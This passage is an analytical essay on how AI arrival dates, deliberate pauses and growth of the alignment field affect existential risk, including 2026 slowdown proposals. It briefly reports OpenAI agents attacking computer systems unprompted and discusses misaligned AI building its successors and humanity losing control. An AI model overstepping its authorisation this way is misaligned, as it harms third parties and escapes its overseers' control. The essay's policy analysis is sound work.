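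Under this rule, the recent change in forecasts should also have had only a small effect on risk. Moving arrival from 2030 to 2027, as Lifland did, removes about one doubling of human research, which would raise a 30 percent risk to between 31.5 and 33 percent. Yet *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. The lost research-years can't explain that much worry. Lifland and colleagues are more concerned that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and might use a misaligned one to build its successors.

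Dates matter far more if the response function is steep. If the difficulty threshold is evenly spread over a 350-fold range, ten more years of 25 percent annual growth add 38 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent if researchers fail and 5 percent if they succeed, this lowers the overall risk by 32 points. A difference of 26 years would lower it from 90 percent to 5 percent. If everyone shared this response function, arrival dates could in principle explain most of the disagreement.

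The survey suggests that differences in expected dates explain little of the disagreement, since they accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in the answers. Disagreement about what happens if alignment fails can produce a large gap in risk estimates even between people who expect the same date. Suppose two people both expect AI in 12 years and agree that researchers have a 46 percent chance of solving alignment by then. If one thinks failure leads to catastrophe 90 percent of the time and the other thinks it does so 30 percent of the time, their estimates of the overall risk are 51 and 19 percent.

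## Why the cause of a delay matters

The delay multiplier, (1 + r)^d, assumes that the alignment field keeps growing at the same rate if advanced AI arrives later. Whether growth would stay the same depends on why AI is late. Advanced AI may be harder to build than engineers expected, or companies and governments may slow it down on purpose. A slowdown may also end in a burst of progress that makes up much of the lost time.

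### Slow progress, slowdowns and catch-up

If AI is harder to build than expected, it may still arrive only a little later, because the workforce building it is growing. Suppose capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, grows by 35 percent a year and alignment research by 21 percent. If transformative AI turns out to need twice as much capabilities research as expected, it arrives only 2.3 years late. By then, alignment researchers will have done 55 percent more work than they would have by the expected date.

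Some of that extra work may be on the wrong systems. If advanced AI arrives late because present methods don't lead to it, experiments on today's models will be less relevant to whatever replaces them. A deliberate slowdown avoids this problem because researchers can spend the time studying the kind of AI that companies will later build.

A deliberate slowdown can also bring more people into alignment. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Six weeks of work by the 604 people McAleese counted comes to about 70 research-years, which 100 people would match in a little over eight months. Many of the transferred staff will work on computer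 security instead of alignment, and a pause at one company may not delay transformative AI at all. Even so, the transfer could easily add more research than the delay.

If companies stop training new models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they can advance very quickly once they resume, which can cancel most of the delay. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, because the sudden advance would be riskier than steady progress and people would have had less practice with weaker systems. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that cheap hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford a safety team.

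Suppose AI is five years away when a three-year pause begins, and progress afterwards runs at twice its normal speed. AI then arrives two and a half years after the pause ends, only six months later than it would have without the pause. If the alignment field grows 30 percent a year, those six months increase the total research done before AI arrives by 14 percent, while a full three-year delay would increase it by 120 percent. The faster progress also halves the length of the automation window.

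Some people have defended the opposite trade, which is to speed AI up early so that progress is slower near the end. One online commenter imagined that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had come out in 2010. Researchers would have used up the easy improvements sooner, and progress near the dangerous stage would have been slower. If losing a year now adds half a year near the end, and a late year is worth twice as much as an early one, the trade breaks even.

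The trade reduces the total amount of research done before AI arrives. With AI arriving six months earlier, a field growing by 30 percent a year would have done 12 percent less work by then. The argument for the trade works only if research becomes more useful as AI advances, regardless of the date. The commenter thought most alignment work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to the catastrophe. At that rate, half a year of work at the end would make up for five years of early work. But the half-year gained at the end is also a guess, and without it the trade would only make AI arrive sooner.

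### Whether the field would keep growing

A long pause could make AI look like a distant problem, and people might stop joining the field. The field's history gives some reason to expect this, because the number of technical safety staff grew slowly from 2010 to 2020 and much faster afterwards, as AI visibly improved. The number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also grew from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, or about 88 percent a year.

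The companies' behaviour also suggests that the nearness of advanced AI matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

On the other hand, the field grew quickly when most people thought advanced AI was decades away. If about 30 people worked on alignment in 2015, as one of them recalled, and 300 did in 2022, the field grew by 39 percent a year. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus still put the median date for AGI at 2041. But the forecast dates were getting closer during those years, so a date that moves closer may attract people even when it is far off.

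Climate change shows that a slow danger can support a very large workforce. The United Kingdom had about 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in 2023. But most of these workers build or run things that customers pay for, while alignment research depends heavily on philanthropy and a few companies.

People might react differently to a deliberate pause than to a technical stall. A stall makes the original worry look mistaken, whereas a pause leaves dangerous systems in existence and amounts to an official statement that they are dangerous. Bostrom thinks calls for a pause could raise safety funding, because governments might prefer paying for safety research to pausing. Such calls could also lead AI companies to unite defensively and marginalise safety researchers. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when it would help.

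The table shows how much total research before AI arrives depends on hiring during a pause. In each case, the field has always grown by 30 percent a year, AI is five years away without a pause, and a three-year pause comes either now or just before AI would have arrived. Outside the pause, growth stays at 30 percent. The last two columns give total research as a multiple of the total without a pause.

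| Yearly growth during the pause | Pause now | Pause just before arrival |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0.98 | 1.7 |
| 0% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 14% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.5 |

If headcount falls by 10 percent a year during an early three-year pause, the extra years do not increase total research, because the field is smaller when the pause ends and stays smaller in every later year than it would have been without the pause. A late pause carries much less of this risk, because the field is already large and would do a lot of research in three years even while shrinking.

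### The total and the ratio

Time can add to the total amount of alignment research while alignment falls further behind capabilities. If alignment grows by 21 percent a year and capabilities by 35, five years multiply total alignment research by 2.6 but cut its ratio to capabilities research to 0.58 of today's:

(1.21 / 1.35)^5 = 0.58

The 35 percent figure is the middle of a range suggested by a reader of McAleese's 2025 count. The reader noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers published each year was doubling about every two years. If the staff figures cover four years, OpenAI grew by 78 percent a year and the other two by at least 32 percent, while the number of papers grew by 41 percent. Paper counts are probably the better guide, because employees include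 salespeople and lawyers. Acceptances at the three main conferences rose 2.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, or 36 percent a year, which fits the range.

In 2026, though, the number of people is no longer a good measure of capabilities work. Cotra estimates that AI has raised effective research labour at Anthropic about tenfold, so 35 percent is far too low a growth rate once AI labour is included. If capabilities labour only doubled each year while alignment labour grew by 21 percent, the ratio of alignment to capabilities labour would fall to 0.08 of today's in five years. AI can also do alignment research, and if it multiplied both kinds of labour equally, the ratio would again fall to 0.58 of today's. But capabilities research usually gives quicker feedback, so it may gain more from AI.

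Whether the ratio of alignment to capabilities research matters depends on whether advances in capabilities create new alignment problems. If alignment takes a fixed amount of work, the total done before advanced AI arrives determines whether researchers finish in time. Fast capabilities research then does its harm by bringing the arrival date forward, so also penalising the low ratio would count that harm twice. If each advance creates new alignment problems, the required work grows too, and researchers can fall behind even as the total they have done increases.

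In that second case, whether a delay helps or hurts alignment can depend on its cause. A five-year delay would leave alignment further behind if technical progress were slow and ever more people were trying to overcome the obstacles, but it would raise the ratio 2.6-fold if capabilities research stopped growing during those years.

### The case for buying time

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, who wrote the buying-time essay that Akash posted, had until a few months earlier nearly always urged technical people to work on alignment itself. Their argument is the general form of Emrik's break-even rule. For a typical researcher with n years left in a field of p people, winning a delay of m years is better than doing research when

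m · p > n

With five years left and a field of 604, the break-even delay is three days.

This holds for one person, but not for the whole field. Suppose a fraction f of a field of constant size gives up research to campaign for a delay. The others then need enough extra time to replace the lost work, and the break-even delay becomes

m = f · n / (1 − f)

If a tenth of alignment researchers spend five years campaigning for a delay, they must delay advanced AI by nearly seven months for the rest to make up the lost research, and if half of them campaign, the delay must be five years. People who would never have done alignment research can campaign without reducing the amount of research done.

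Another commenter checked Linch's ratio of 100 to 1 by counting only people at the frontier and got the same result, 3,000 to 30. Emrik thought the opponents cancelled out of the comparison because they also make alignment research less likely to succeed in time. That answers Linch's objection about numbers but not about opposed interests. Someone also replied to Linch that a large AI industry has more people to persuade. By 2026 the number of opponents looked less decisive, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits.

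The formula also leaves out when the delay happens. If a cautious company slows down alone, it uses up its lead over rivals, which it might have used for safety work just before a dangerous system was ready. Mathur reports that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Rules that bind every company avoid this loss and can reserve the delay for that final period.

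### Risks that build up during the wait

McAleese's 2022 paper assumes that each year of delay lowers AI risk by about one percentage point, from a starting risk of 50 percent, and compares this gain with the other dangers people would face in the meantime. Under the break-even rule, delay should continue as long as a year's research lowers AI risk by more than the year adds in all other existential risks.

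How much risk a delay adds depends on which kind of risk one counts. State risks last as long as the world stays vulnerable, so they accumulate over time. Using Ord's figures, McAleese puts the risk of existential catastrophe per century at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at 1 in 10,000 for natural risks. All state risks together come to about 0.003 percent a year, so a delay of 1,000 years would add only about three percentage points.

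Step risks come from a single dangerous event, such as the invention of a new technology, and do not grow just because the event comes later. Superintelligence is a step risk. The other step risks total about 8 percent this century and come mostly from engineered pandemics and technologies nobody has foreseen. Spread evenly over the century, that would be 0.08 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the assumed gain from alignment research, but the risk won't be spread evenly. A short delay to superintelligence might add no step risk, or it might let a dangerous technology arrive first when it would otherwise have come after.

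The order in which superintelligence and other dangerous technologies arrive matters because an aligned superintelligence might help people survive the technologies invented after it. McAleese prefers to slow those technologies as well as AI. A reader of the paper doubted that aligned AI would eliminate all other risks, and McAleese agreed that governments might go to war over it. If aligned AI would protect people less than the paper assumes, delaying it does less harm.

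If research has logarithmic returns, the constant gain of one point a year requires the field to grow exponentially. At 21 percent annual growth, that gain means each doubling of total research lowers the risk by 3.6 points. If headcount stopped growing, the next ten years would lower the risk by 5.6 points instead of ten. Removing all 50 points would take almost 14 doublings, by which time a field of 300 people would have grown to about four million.

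If late research is more relevant, the field might not need to be so large, but the paper doesn't estimate this effect. It also defends the straight line by noting that even uneven progress has an average rate. But an average doesn't help someone deciding about next year, since most of the progress could come early or late. One reader doubted that cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 would take as little time as cutting it from 50 to 49, and McAleese conceded that the paper may have underestimated diminishing returns.

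Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress usually lowers total existential risk. In their basic model, each level of technology carries some yearly risk, and civilisation can survive in the long run only if that risk eventually falls towards zero. Faster progress means less time at the dangerous levels. With a risk of 1 percent a year, a dangerous period of 20 years has an 18 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At half the speed, the period lasts 40 years and the chance is 33 percent.

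But this result requires safety to speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology advances as (1 + t)^k, while safety measures cut the risk by a factor of (1 + t)² on a fixed schedule. The total hazard over all time is then

∫ (1 + t)^(k − 2) dt, from t = 0 to ∞, = 1 / (1 − k)

for k below 1. If k is 0.5, the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 14 percent. If technology stands still (k = 0), it is 37 percent, and if k is 1 or more, it is zero.

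The counterexample applies to alignment if the pace at which people join the field and learn doesn't depend on how quickly AI advances. Slower AI progress then gives them more time. If the field grows only because AI is getting closer, slowing AI also slows alignment research, and the counterexample doesn't apply.

### What waiting costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. In his models, he counts only people alive today and assumes they would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with a successful one. Under those assumptions, launching immediately is better than never launching if the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97 percent.

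Launching later may be better. Forty years of remaining life corresponds to a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, so waiting is worthwhile only while research improves people's chances by more than that each year. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting is better under Bostrom's equations until the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Reaching that level takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50 percent and eight months from 20 percent.

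The alignment field's growth rate can determine whether it is better to wait or to launch at once. Suppose each doubling of research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk and the field grows by 30 percent a year. The risk then falls by about 4 percent of its current value each year. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best wait is about seven years. But if the field grows by only 14 percent a year, the best choice for people now alive is to launch at once.

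The model's result also depends on how much people value the distant future. If the starting risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 1 percent of the risk a year, launching immediately is best. With the same risks, if people value each later year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the best wait is 29 years. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. Counting them would make extinction a far greater loss, and so would normally favour waiting longer.

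In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is a short pause after AGI becomes possible but before companies use it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. In one case, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first few months, then at 25 percent for a year, then at 5 percent. If AGI is already available and the risk is 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If AGI is still five years away and safety progress until then is only 5 percent a year, the best choice is to reach AGI without delay and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

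This model ties safety progress to the stage of AI development and leaves out the size of the field, so it misses a drawback of rushing the early years, which is that the field has less time to grow before the final pause. If the field grows by 30 percent a year, and AGI arrived today instead of five years from now, the field would have only 27 percent as many researchers for that pause.

### Proposals from 2026

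In June, Moon's *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected AI to be able to build its own successors soon and thought companies might have to slow down. In September, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating limits among democratic countries, and then seeking a global agreement. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) named competition, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics as the main obstacles.

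Amodei thinks the pause that some people wanted in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If human research grows 21 percent a year, that extra time would multiply the total by only 1.2 to 1.5, so the case for a delay depends mostly on late research being more useful.

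In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a full pause but called for laws that would include a limit on how fast AI can build its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes one possible version, a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop the next. If a 90-day wait delayed transformative AI by the full 90 days, it would add about 150 research-years from a field of 604, an increase of nearly 5 percent. Four such waits in a row would add about a year of delay. Each wait could add more alignment research if the rule let companies use the new model for that research in the meantime.

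A working paper by researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposes a much longer pause, which William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, manufacturers would make chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. This would keep companies from stockpiling new training chips during the pause, though algorithms could still improve. If advanced AI is now two years away and the alignment field keeps growing by 21 percent a year, a ten-year pause multiplies the total alignment research done before it arrives by 6.7. If headcount stays flat until the pause ends, the pause multiplies that total by 2.3.

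Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. If the ban held, alignment researchers would no longer have to finish their work before superintelligence arrived, though less powerful AI could still be dangerous.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, as described in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by how well a model predicts text, and making the first depend on whether people can monitor the model.

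Under a rule like this, the delay lasts as long as the research takes. If the first threshold required another 1,000 research-years, a field of 604 researchers growing by 21 percent a year would take 1.4 years to complete them. A field twice that size would take about nine months. A company that wanted to move faster would therefore have a commercial reason to hire more safety researchers, so the slowdown could make the field grow.
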